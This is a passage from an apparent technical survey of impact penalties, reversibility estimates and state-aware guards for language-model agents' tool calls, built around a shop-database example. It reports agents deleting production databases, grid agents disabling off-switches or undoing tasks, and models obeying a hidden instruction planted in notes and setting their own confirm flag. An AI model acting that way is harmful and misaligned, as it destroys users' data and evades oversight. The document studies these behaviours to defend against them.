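Suppose the shop has only four possible states, depending on whether each `orders` table is intact. The agent can drop either table in one step and rebuild the test table in one step, but it can never fully restore the production table. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and doing nothing as the baseline, the reachabilities are:

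| State to reach | After doing nothing | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tables intact | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Only the test table gone | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the production table gone | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Both tables gone | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Average loss** | | **0.005** | **0.498** |

B scores 100 times as high as A, and no rule about production databases was necessary.

An older, simpler measure is based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. It would also separate A from B, with scores of 0.01 and 1. But any irreversible change gets the maximum score of 1, so losing one order for good counts as much as losing 3,000. An agent that has to make one irreversible change can then make many more without raising its score.

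Relative reachability takes a lot of computation because it compares every state with every other. The shop's systems have a trillion possible states, which make about $10^{24}$ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version isn't practical beyond simple grids. Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight, although they suggest learning weights from human feedback.

### Choosing a baseline

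The score depends on the state used for comparison, and a badly chosen one can reward strange behavior:

| Baseline | State used for comparison | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the agent began | Interference: the agent stops changes that others make |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing since it began | Offsetting: the agent finishes a task and then undoes it |
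| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent doesn't repair delayed damage |

Customers add 500 orders an hour to `shop_prod`. A measure that compares the current state with the starting state can count these orders as the agent's side effects, so the agent might improve its score by blocking customers from ordering.

The inaction baseline avoids this because the orders would arrive anyway. But suppose a faulty scheduled job is about to delete the production table, and the owner asks the agent to stop it. If the agent had done nothing, the table would be gone, so a surviving table counts as a lasting deviation from the baseline. The agent could stop the job, collect its reward and then delete the table itself to end the deviation.

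Stepwise inaction compares the result of each action with the result of skipping only that action. This is the same comparison, between $T(s,a)$ and $T(s,\varnothing)$, that defines a call's consequence. Comparing how the two states change over time, with no further action in either case, also captures later effects.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines with an agent that learned by trial and error over 10,000 rounds of each game, and repeated every test 20 times. In Sushi, the agent should walk to a goal without taking a customer's dish off a conveyor belt. In Vase, it should rescue a vase from the belt and not put it back. In Box, it should push a box aside but not into a corner, from which it can't recover the box. With the discounted version of relative reachability given above, the results were:

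| Game | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Vase | Succeeds | Puts the vase back | Succeeds |
| Box | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The simpler measure failed the Box game with every baseline because pushing the box in any direction already produced the maximum score. Each game is so small that it shows little more than whether a particular flaw is present. Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing.

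### What the agent can still achieve

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it gets a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them. In its averaged form, the penalty for action $a$ is

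$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \rvert$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent can expect to achieve on goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ and then works towards that goal as well as possible. The baseline is stepwise inaction. During training, the agent receives its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the penalty, and the 2019 version also scales the penalty by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing.

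For the shop, suppose the auxiliary goals are answering customer queries, producing the monthly report and running the tests. The values are invented:

| Goal | After doing nothing | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customer queries | 90 | 90 | 5 |
| Produce the monthly report | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Run the tests | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| **Average change** | | **3.3** | **51.7** |

A changes only the last goal, so its score is $(0 + 0 + 10)/3 = 3.3$. B scores $(85 + 70 + 0)/3 = 51.7$. D would score the same as B, because an empty table is as useless for queries and reports as a missing one. A guard with a threshold of 20 would allow A and block B and D, regardless of how the agent wrote them.

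Now suppose the developer keeps only the goal of running the tests. A then scores 10 and B scores 0, so the ranking reverses. A guard with a threshold of 5 would block A, the harmless call, and allow B, the destructive one.

A less extreme choice of goals can have the same effect. Suppose the developer keeps the other two goals but adds more that depend on the test table, each falling from 70 to 60 after A. With 15 such goals, B still scores slightly higher than A (9.1 to 8.8), but with 16, A scores higher than B (8.9 to 8.6). This could easily happen if a developer took the goals from an agent's past work, and that work was mostly testing. The goals determine what counts as important, much as the weights do in Tversky's theory of similarity.

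The score also understates rare disasters. Call C, which reaches production 2% of the time, would score

$$0.98 \times 3.3 + 0.02 \times 51.7 \approx 4.3$$

This is barely more than A, and a guard with a threshold of 20 would let it through even though each call loses 200 units on average. A goal can't lose more than its whole value, so B scores only about 15 times as high as A, although it does 10,000 times the harm. A guard would do better to score the worst plausible outcome of C.

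Turner and colleagues generated their goals at random. They argue that most goals have needs in common, so an agent that can still achieve many random ones can probably still do what its designers really want. They count increases in the agent's ability to achieve these goals as well as decreases. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost anything, and a measure that counted only losses would miss this.

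### AUP in grids and in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid games. In the first four, the agent had to avoid, respectively, trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase without putting it back in danger. The researchers used 30 random goals by default, though five were enough in the crate game.

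| Method | Games passed | Games failed |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | 5 | None |
| AUP with a starting-state baseline | 3 | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP with an inaction baseline | 4 | Vase |
| AUP counting only decreases | 4 | Off-switch |
| AUP without a model for looking ahead | 4 | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability | 3 | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | 2 | Crate, person, off-switch |

Without looking ahead, the agent got almost no penalty for disabling the off-switch. It had two steps to disable the switch, so it could wait one step and still be able to stay on. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.996 and staying on as the only goal, the penalty would be 1 instead of 250.

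The version of relative reachability in this test used the inaction baseline and counted only decreases. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five games if it used the same design choices as AUP, so the table doesn't show that goals work better than reachable states.

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduces a much harder test, built from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The ordinary agents they trained did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

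Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents to build or remove certain cells. The reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. For attainable utility preservation (AUP), they first trained a small network on random play to summarise each screen as one number. AUP's single auxiliary goal was to make that number high.

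| Task | Side effects with AUP, compared with the same agent without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a goal that contains no information about green cells. But performance became worse with four or eight goals. Turner and colleagues were surprised by this and couldn't explain it. When they increased the weight of the penalty too far, the agent stopped moving. A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting grid did better on side effects in two of the three tasks without random cells, though the agent earned somewhat less reward. With random cells, this penalty usually prevented the agent from earning any reward. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same grids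 used in training, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more grids.

Papers often say that a penalty gives an agent an "incentive" to be careful. Turner later called this a misconception in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a post about the SafeLife paper, arguing that rewards shape what a system learns but need not become its aim. An agent trained with an impact penalty may therefore behave differently in situations its training didn't cover. A guard that calculates the score before every call doesn't have this particular problem.

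### Keeping future tasks possible

Side effects matter partly because somebody will want to use the same environment afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn this idea into a reward for leaving possible future tasks achievable:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T, b_T) = \beta D \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(b_T))}\right]$$

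$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and each task is to reach some state. $N_i$ is the number of steps task $i$ takes from the agent's state $s_T$ or from the baseline state $b_T$. The factor $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter, and $D$ is 1 at the end of the current task and $1-\gamma$ before that.

The baseline is inaction from the start. Suppose a future task would take three steps if the agent had done nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the term for that task is $0.99^3 = 0.97$. The term falls to 0.90 if the agent's actions mean the task will take ten steps, and to 0 if they make it impossible. If they make the task quicker, the term stays at 0.97. This prevents interference, since the agent gains nothing from saving things that would have been lost anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove this for deterministic environments, where the method also rewards the same behavior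 as relative reachability.

They compared it with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The figures are average numbers of unwanted acts per round:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Returning to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
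| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In this Vase game, the vase stood in the agent's path. The approximation made far fewer mistakes than an agent with no extra reward, but with three boxes it still caused about one side effect per round. A game with three boxes is very simple compared with a company's systems.

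The choice of baseline reverses the earlier recommendation. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues favoured stepwise inaction because it avoids offsetting, but in 2020 they argued that some offsetting is desirable. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will break a vase if the door is left open. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so stepwise inaction gives the agent no reason to close the door. Similarly, an agent might switch off the shop's backups to run a migration. After that, doing nothing means having no backups, so the agent receives no further penalty for leaving them off.

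One proposed way to prevent bad offsetting is to reward the result instead of the act. An agent rewarded for every moment the vase is intact has no reason to put it back on the belt. This works only if the designer describes the task correctly.

### Objections that a better baseline doesn't answer

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed this work in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* and concluded that it was promising for some kinds of side effect but still faced important challenges. Several of these challenges matter for tool calls.

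A very small change can do great harm. Suppose an agent posts the password of `shop_prod` on a public forum. The shop can still answer queries, produce its report and run its tests, so AUP may give the call a score of 0. In theory, an accurate $Q_i$ would include what attackers do next, but somebody would have to predict the attack to calculate it.

The developer could instead add a fourth goal, keeping customer data private, which the leak lowers from 100 to 0. The leak then scores 25, compared with 2.5 for A and 38.8 for B. But this requires the developer to think of the harm in advance, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary. If there were 100 goals and the leak affected only this one, it would score 1. Using the largest change instead of the average prevents this dilution, but it doesn't help if no goal covers the leak.

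Some large changes are wanted. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette. They balance the penalty against the task reward, so that an agent breaks eggs for an omelette but doesn't break a vase to save a few steps. A guard usually has no task reward to weigh against the penalty. AUP can still recognise some harmless deletions. If the shop has already moved its orders to a new system, dropping the old table leaves all three goals achievable, and B scores about 0. But if a customer asks the shop to erase their records, the call is meant to cause the loss. In such cases, it is better to respond to a high score by asking the owner than by refusing.

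Armstrong and Levinstein suggested allowing a specific large effect by leaving it out of the measure. In one proposal, two systems each calculate one coordinate for a laser meant to deflect an asteroid. Each does its calculation as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and its own answer would change nothing. The method fails if the systems can observe each other, and it is poorly suited to ordinary tasks such as running a database.

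Doing nothing can also be harmful. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as having no impact. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline represents what happens by default and doesn't have to be safe. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one that suits every task. The problem is worse for a guard that checks an agent's calls, because an agent that forgets to start the nightly backup makes no call for the guard to check.

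A threshold applied to each call can miss damage done in many small steps. If an agent deleted the latest 3,000 orders one at a time and the damage were spread evenly, each call would score about 0.02 and pass. To catch this, a guard would have to keep a running total. In training, the penalties for these calls already add up to 51.7, the same as for one large deletion.

All of these measures also require either a model of how the environment behaves or a lot of experience acting in it. Turner and colleagues' agents learned the penalties for their actions by acting at random for thousands of rounds, which the shop can't allow on its production database. A language model that predicts consequences could estimate the values instead, but its mistakes would then affect the score.

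### Impact penalties for language-model agents

Few researchers have applied these measures to language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* notes that work on such agents has mostly looked at harmful actions during evaluation. One example is *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested 11 models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent took an unauthorised action with a side effect, such as writing to the wrong object. The rate was 38.8% when the instructions were ambiguous. Among models that completed similar shares of their tasks, the rate varied by a factor of up to 4.7. The test records whether a side effect occurred but not how large it was.

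The closest relative of AUP is a method from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the values $Q_i$ with scores $q_i$ from other language models, which act as overseers:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \lvert q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \rvert$$

where $a_0$ is a cautious default action. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness minus $\lambda\Delta$. After each step, the method adjusts $\lambda$ by

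$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm the agent just did, from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the developer will accept. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, one full violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.095, and it takes 19 harmless steps to bring it back down. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below the target if the default action is always harmless and the overseers score every other action differently from it.

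They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged one issue, such as honesty or harm. In one game the results were:

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
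| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With the loosest target, the agent committed far fewer violations without losing reward. In a test with a coding agent, the observed rate also stayed close to the target. But the method needs feedback on how much harm each action did, and it adjusts only after some harm has happened, which is too late for a shop that can't accept even one deleted production table. Overman and Bayati say it isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

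The overseers' scores also differ from AUP's values because they are opinions about an action and needn't depend on what the agent could do afterwards.

### Estimating whether an action can be undone

Reversibility is a narrower concept than impact, and a program can learn to estimate it from experience. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes one method, which trains a classifier to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the change back. If a vase often goes from whole to broken and never from broken to whole, breaking it is probably irreversible. An agent can then avoid such changes or ask a person for help.

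In the shop's records, the test table would disappear and come back many times, so the classifier could learn that A is reversible. The records would contain few or no examples of B. How often something has been restored is also an imperfect guide to whether it can be, because a company may have excellent backups that it has never needed to use.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) points out further weaknesses of this method. It covers only a fixed period, so it can miss changes that take longer to reverse, and it applies the same threshold to very different situations. The paper instead proposes keeping a running estimate of how often the agent actually returns to an earlier state, and combining it with a mechanism for undoing bad steps.

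Two recent projects for language-model agents rely mostly on people's knowledge of the tools. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an expert writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before a call runs, the program searches for a sequence of calls that would undo it and checks some conditions against the current state. A step that fully reverses an effect scores close to 1. A step that only compensates for it scores $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w$ is the expert's confidence and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the size of the remaining loss. An irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the original call if that score is below 0.80.

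B's score depends heavily on how the expert describes the loss. Restoring `shop_prod` from its backup recovers all but 3,000 of 2,000,000 orders, or 99.85%. If the expert set $w_{\text{loss}}$ to the missing share, 0.0015, with a confidence of 0.95, B would score 0.949 and the guard would allow it. If the expert described the lost orders as irreversible, B would score 0.

Kang and colleagues tested the guard on customer service tasks with six models. These are the changes in average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of them:

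| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The guard helped in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type, mostly with weaker models. A weak agent makes more mistakes, so it may benefit from almost any guard that blocks some of its calls. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm.

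*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tools into five classes, R0 to R4. To count as exactly reversible, a call must meet three conditions. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. B fails the first condition because the backup is six hours old. The PocketOS deletion would fail the second because the company needed Railway to recover its data. The leaked password fails the third, which no backup can fix.

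They classified 536 tools with help from AI. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, also with AI suggestions, only 75 stayed the same, so assigning the classes takes a lot of judgment. They then replayed recorded agent runs to see which calls their guard would have stopped for approval. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular call, while a simple rule that separated reading from writing would have stopped 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have required 1,904 approvals, only 9 more than the simple rule. All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so they are weak evidence of how well the classes predict whether a company can restore its data.

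Their experiments with files and databases also show that restoring an old version can erase changes other people have made since the agent's mistake. Suppose the agent runs D and nobody notices for an hour. The empty table still accepts orders, so 500 new ones arrive. If the shop then simply replaces the table with its backup, it loses those too, and the total lost rises from 3,000 orders to 3,500.

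## Checks that read the state of the environment

For call C, a state-aware check can simply read the variable that the text leaves open. For any database deletion, it finds the real target, reads whether that target is production, counts what would change, tests whether a restore would bring it back, and decides. It then runs the call only if those facts still hold. For the four calls, it would find:

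| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real target | `shop_test` | `shop_prod` | Whatever `$SHOP_DB` holds | `shop_prod` |
| Role | Test | Production | As for A or B | Production |
| Rows that would go | 40 | 2,000,000 | As for A or B | 2,000,000 |
| Orders lost after a restore | None | 3,000 | As for A or B | 3,000 |
| Decision | Allow | Ask the owner | As for A or B | Ask the owner |

B and D have the same entry in every row, although they are different commands.

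### Finding the real target

To settle C, the guard can run a query over the same connection that would carry out the deletion:

```
SELECT current_database();
```

In PostgreSQL this returns the name of the connected database. Reading `$SHOP_DB` from another program is less reliable, because each program has its own copy of its environment variables. If two servers have databases with the same name, the guard also needs the server's address. The guard should then put the real name into the call, so that later changes to the variable have no effect.

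Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, show what happens when an agent doesn't check the state of its environment before acting. They gave small open-weight models maintenance tasks on nine database systems, in 9,468 trials. In Valkey, an in-memory database system, the command `FLUSHDB` doesn't name a database and empties the one that the connection is using. Every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data. Of the 57 Valkey trials with permanent losses, 23 involved a `FLUSHDB` that the agent meant for staging. Querying the current database first would have prevented these losses, as would a different layout.

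Some access-control systems already work this way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes one called ZTAC. Before authorising a request, ZTAC identifies the object that the request would reach. At the moment of use, it checks that the operation reaches that same object.

### Reading whether the target is production

A database's name is only a clue to its role. Cloud services let owners tag their resources with labels such as `environment: production`, and a guard can read these tags. An *admission rule* puts the check in the system that receives the request. For example, the rule might reject any deletion of a resource tagged as production unless the owner has approved it. It would apply to every request through that system, whether it comes from a person, a script or an agent. It would also work for `vega` and `orion`, whose names don't indicate their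 roles.

Tags can be missing or wrong. If `orion` holds customer data but has no tag, this rule lets an agent delete it. A safer rule allows deletion only when the tag says `environment: test`. A missing tag then causes a false block, which somebody can fix by adding the tag.

A wrong tag is more dangerous. Someone might create a production database by copying the settings of a test one, including its tag. The guard can catch some of these errors by checking how people use the database. If `orders` gained 500 rows in the last hour, customers are probably using the database, even if it is tagged as a test. A lack of new rows is much weaker evidence that a database is only for testing, because an archive of customer records may not gain any.

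### Counting what would change

A *dry run* reports what a call would change without changing it. Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a set of configuration files, has a `plan` command for this. It lists each proposed change and ends with a line such as:

```
Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A guard can pause any plan that would destroy a resource and look up what that resource is. According to Kaya and colleagues, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club in February 2026 ran `terraform destroy` with an out-of-date state file, Terraform's record of the resources it manages, and deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. AWS support recovered the data a day later from a snapshot it held internally. A plan would probably have listed the database, but the agent or a guard would still have had to recognise it as production.

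For a database, the guard can run the deletion inside a transaction and then cancel it:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders;
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL returns `DELETE 2000000` for the second line, and the third line restores every row. Before the rollback, the guard can also count the rows in related tables to check whether the deletion would remove rows there too. If the second line were a `DROP TABLE`, the table would be missing until the rollback. In both cases the number of orders the shop can read falls from 2,000,000 to 0, so the guard treats D like B.

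Counting rows also catches calls that satisfy rules about wording. *Soteria* (2026) includes rules that forbid `DROP TABLE` and require every `DELETE` query to contain a `WHERE` clause, which normally limits the deletion to certain rows. These rules stop B and D, but they allow `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id > 0`, which removes every order if all the order numbers are positive.

A dry run can itself have effects. `prisma migrate diff` only compares two structures, but it empties its scratch database. In MySQL, `DROP TABLE` ends the current transaction and takes effect immediately, so a dry run that executes B and then tries to roll it back would permanently delete the table. In PostgreSQL the rollback works, but the table stays locked until it happens. At 500 orders an hour, a one-minute lock would delay about eight orders. If a deletion makes the database send an email, a rollback can't recall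 it. Counting the rows with a `SELECT` query avoids these problems, but it doesn't show whether the deletion would cascade to other tables.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) applies a similar method to shell commands. Its system, CAPER, saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated environment), runs the command in the container and records what it does. CAPER keeps the result if the approver allows the command and restores the snapshot otherwise. This eases a trade-off that *Cordon* (2026) describes between early checks, which can prevent damage, and later ones, which have more behavior to inspect. The method works only for effects inside the container, so CAPER disables the network and just reports attempted connections. An agent that has to reach the shop's database over the network couldn't work with it disabled.

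### Testing whether a restore would work

The age of the latest backup is useful only if the backup works, and GitLab's did not. A better test loads the latest backup into a scratch database and counts the orders, which should come to 1,997,000 in the example. This is too slow before every call, but the shop could run it each night, and the guard could read the date and result of the last test.

Before it allows a call, the guard can also change the state of the environment so that the call does less harm. If it takes a snapshot of `shop_prod` one minute before B runs, the shop loses about eight orders instead of 3,000. At the same harm per order, the harm falls from 10,000 units to less than 30.

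Cassandra, another of the database systems that Kaya and colleagues tested, takes a snapshot by default before it drops or empties a table. Permanent losses occurred in none of its 432 trials with default settings, compared with 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because in more than half of the trials with losses the agent had destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table, and the researchers had purged the MySQL log that might have restored the data. When only original rows are counted, losses ranged from 0% on Cassandra to 11% on Valkey. The researchers also tested Cassandra's snapshots only seconds after each mistake. Snapshots taken only before a table is dropped or emptied with a special command would protect the shop from B but not from D, which deletes rows with an ordinary command.

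*Delayed deletion* keeps the data for a set time after a delete request, as Railway now does for 48 hours. The shop could do the same for B by renaming the table and deleting it two days later. Someone can undo the rename in seconds, but the shop can't take orders until they do, and if nobody notices within two days the data is gone. Customers who ask the shop to erase their records also have to wait longer.

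### Deciding when a fact is missing

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a rule for when a query fails or returns nothing useful. The software lists possible *worlds*, which are versions of the facts that could be true given the evidence. It scores how badly each world fits the evidence and drops those that score above a threshold calculated from past cases. It releases an action only if the action is safe in every remaining world.

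In the paper's example, an agent wants to delete a folder that it remembers as holding temporary files. Deletion is safe if that is still true, but someone may since have turned the folder into a link to shared results, so the software checks whether the folder is a link and who owns it. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not settle either point. For C, the environment could be test or production, and the useful check is to read the variable.

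They tested the rule in a simulation without a language model:

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Make one random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Most of the improvement comes from checking at all, since even one random check removes nearly nine tenths of the unsafe actions. The simulation also made checking easy, because each case had only three to six worlds, the true one was always on the list, and every check gave the right answer. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true world off the list in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. A guard could fail in the same way with `prisma migrate diff` if its list left out the world in which a comparison deletes data.

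They prove that the chance of an unsafe action is at most $\alpha + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of dropping the true world, set by the developer, and $\beta$ is the chance that the list never contained it. The main tests use $\alpha = 0.05$, which is far too high for the shop. Since C's variable points to the test database 98% of the time, the software could drop the production world and release C without checking, at an average loss of 200 units per call. To do better than blocking every call, the shop needs an $\alpha$ of about 1 in 10,000. Their method then needs roughly 10,000 past cases with known answers to give the guarantee, five times as many as they used.

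Some harms depend on facts that no query can return. Suppose an agent is about to email 2,000 customers a joke about late deliveries. The guard can count the recipients and check that they agreed to receive such emails, but it can't look up whether they will be offended or how the joke will affect the shop's reputation. It can still use the count to decide when a person should read the message before it is sent.

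### Asking the owner

The guard asks the owner about B and D, but many systems have no step for this. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined Model Context Protocol tools and the software that connects agents to them. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation step of their own. Of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits, 32 don't ask for approval by default. When they paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications in this group, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, judged from their documentation, lowered this to 47.5%.

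They also had the agent read a list of notes containing a hidden instruction to delete a second note. Four of five low-cost models obeyed in 479 of 960 runs, using developer kits that ask for no approval by default. One version of the tool required `confirm=true`, but the model could set this argument itself. Even when the hidden text didn't mention the argument, 127 of 169 attempts to delete the note succeeded. A confirmation therefore protects the data only if it comes from outside the model.

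### Running the call only if the facts still hold

The state can change after the guard has read it. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that 56 of 66 multi-step agent tasks could contain one, because a later call assumed that something read earlier had not changed. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies a faster version in web browsers, where a page changes after the agent has chosen what to click, so the same click does something else.

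For a single record, the guard can put the condition into the command that makes the change:

```
DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 42 AND status = 'cancelled';
```

A command that deletes order 42 only if it is still cancelled will delete nothing if the customer has reinstated the order. Checking the status in a separate query and then deleting unconditionally would remove the order even if the customer reinstated it between the two steps.

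In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared checks made before a command with checks made inside it, using 16 kinds of infrastructure operation on PostgreSQL. They forced another program to change the data between the check and the action. With a separate check beforehand, 45.5% of trials led to unsafe changes, the same as with no check. Three kinds of check inside the command prevented all unsafe changes, but they differed greatly in how often they blocked the action after a harmless change. Requiring that nothing anywhere had changed blocked it every time, requiring that the record's version number was the same blocked it 80% of the time, and checking only the facts that made the action safe never blocked it.

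The safety of the version check also depended on whether the model or the software supplied the version number. When the guard used the number that the model had written into its call, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. When the software kept the number, none did. In 43.7% of its calls, one model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes this happened to match the new version.

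Checking the conditions inside the command failed in all five tests where the hazard involved a fact those conditions didn't cover. This matters when deleting a whole table, because the role tag and the backup are not in the table. In PostgreSQL, the guard can lock `orders`, repeat its queries and delete the table in a single transaction. The lock stops other programs from changing the rows, but someone can still edit the tag, and the backup can still fail. The guard can only keep the time between checking those facts and deleting the table short.

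Defences outside the database have achieved less. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that rewriting prompts, monitoring the state and merging tools, when used together, reduced these flaws in completed runs only from 12% to 8%.

### Whether agents check for themselves

A separate guard would be less necessary if agents reliably looked up the facts before acting. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases in areas such as customer service, infrastructure and healthcare. The evidence must be about the action's own target. If an agent is about to refund charge C2, looking up charge C1 doesn't count, even if the amounts are the same. Counting the rows in `shop_test` doesn't justify deleting anything in `shop_prod`.

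They tested five models, each in two kinds of agent software, making ten set-ups. In single-action tasks, the agents acted before they had all the required facts in 37% to 67% of the cases in which they tried to act. Once they had the facts, nine set-ups acted correctly 93% to 100% of the time, and the tenth 83%. In three set-ups, the models judged proposed actions correctly at least 95% of the time when they didn't have to investigate, but succeeded in at most 52% of the same cases when they had to gather the facts themselves.

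An agent that acts without looking may still do the right thing, so these rates overstate the damage. A stricter test removed the record needed to decide each case. Three set-ups still acted in 47% to 54% of these cases, and warning them that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. These results are a good reason for the guard to run the queries itself.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) uses pairs of simulated office tasks that differ in one fact, such as whether somebody has approved a payment. A model chooses to check the fact and then act, to act directly, or to do nothing. Zhu then runs the same choice in both versions. Acting directly is harmless in one version and breaks a rule in the other, as with C and its two possible databases.

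The choice depended heavily on advice from other agents. With this advice, the models broke the rule in 21.4% of the risky versions, compared with 5.0% with neutral text and 1.0% with no message. In a follow-up, they broke it in 218 of 219 cases when advised to act directly and in none of 713 when advised to check first. But hiding the advice also lowered success in the harmless versions from 96.5% to 55.9%.

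Telling the models to check prerequisites first lowered violations by 8.9 percentage points, but it lowered success on harmless tasks by the same amount. The tasks were artificial and involved a single action, so the exact trade-off may not apply elsewhere. The results still show that an instruction to check is weaker than a call with a built-in check.

### Declaring what tools do

A guard doesn't need to run all these queries for a call that only reads data. It can identify which calls need them from their *effect types*, the labels such as read and destructive in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. In EffectWorld, that paper's test environment, each tool's developer also declares the tool's *footprint*, the resources it reads and changes. A guard can use the footprint to determine what to query, such as the calendar event that a tool updates. The developer also declares whether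 repeating a call has a further effect, as it does for sending an email but not for cancelling an order.

These declarations can be wrong or out of date. Zhou and Zhang note that a guard will miss harm if the declaration omits an effect, and will block permitted work if it lists effects the tool can't have. A tool may also start sending data to an outside service without a change to its name or arguments. The shop's `run_sql` tool is hard to label because its effect depends on the SQL statement.

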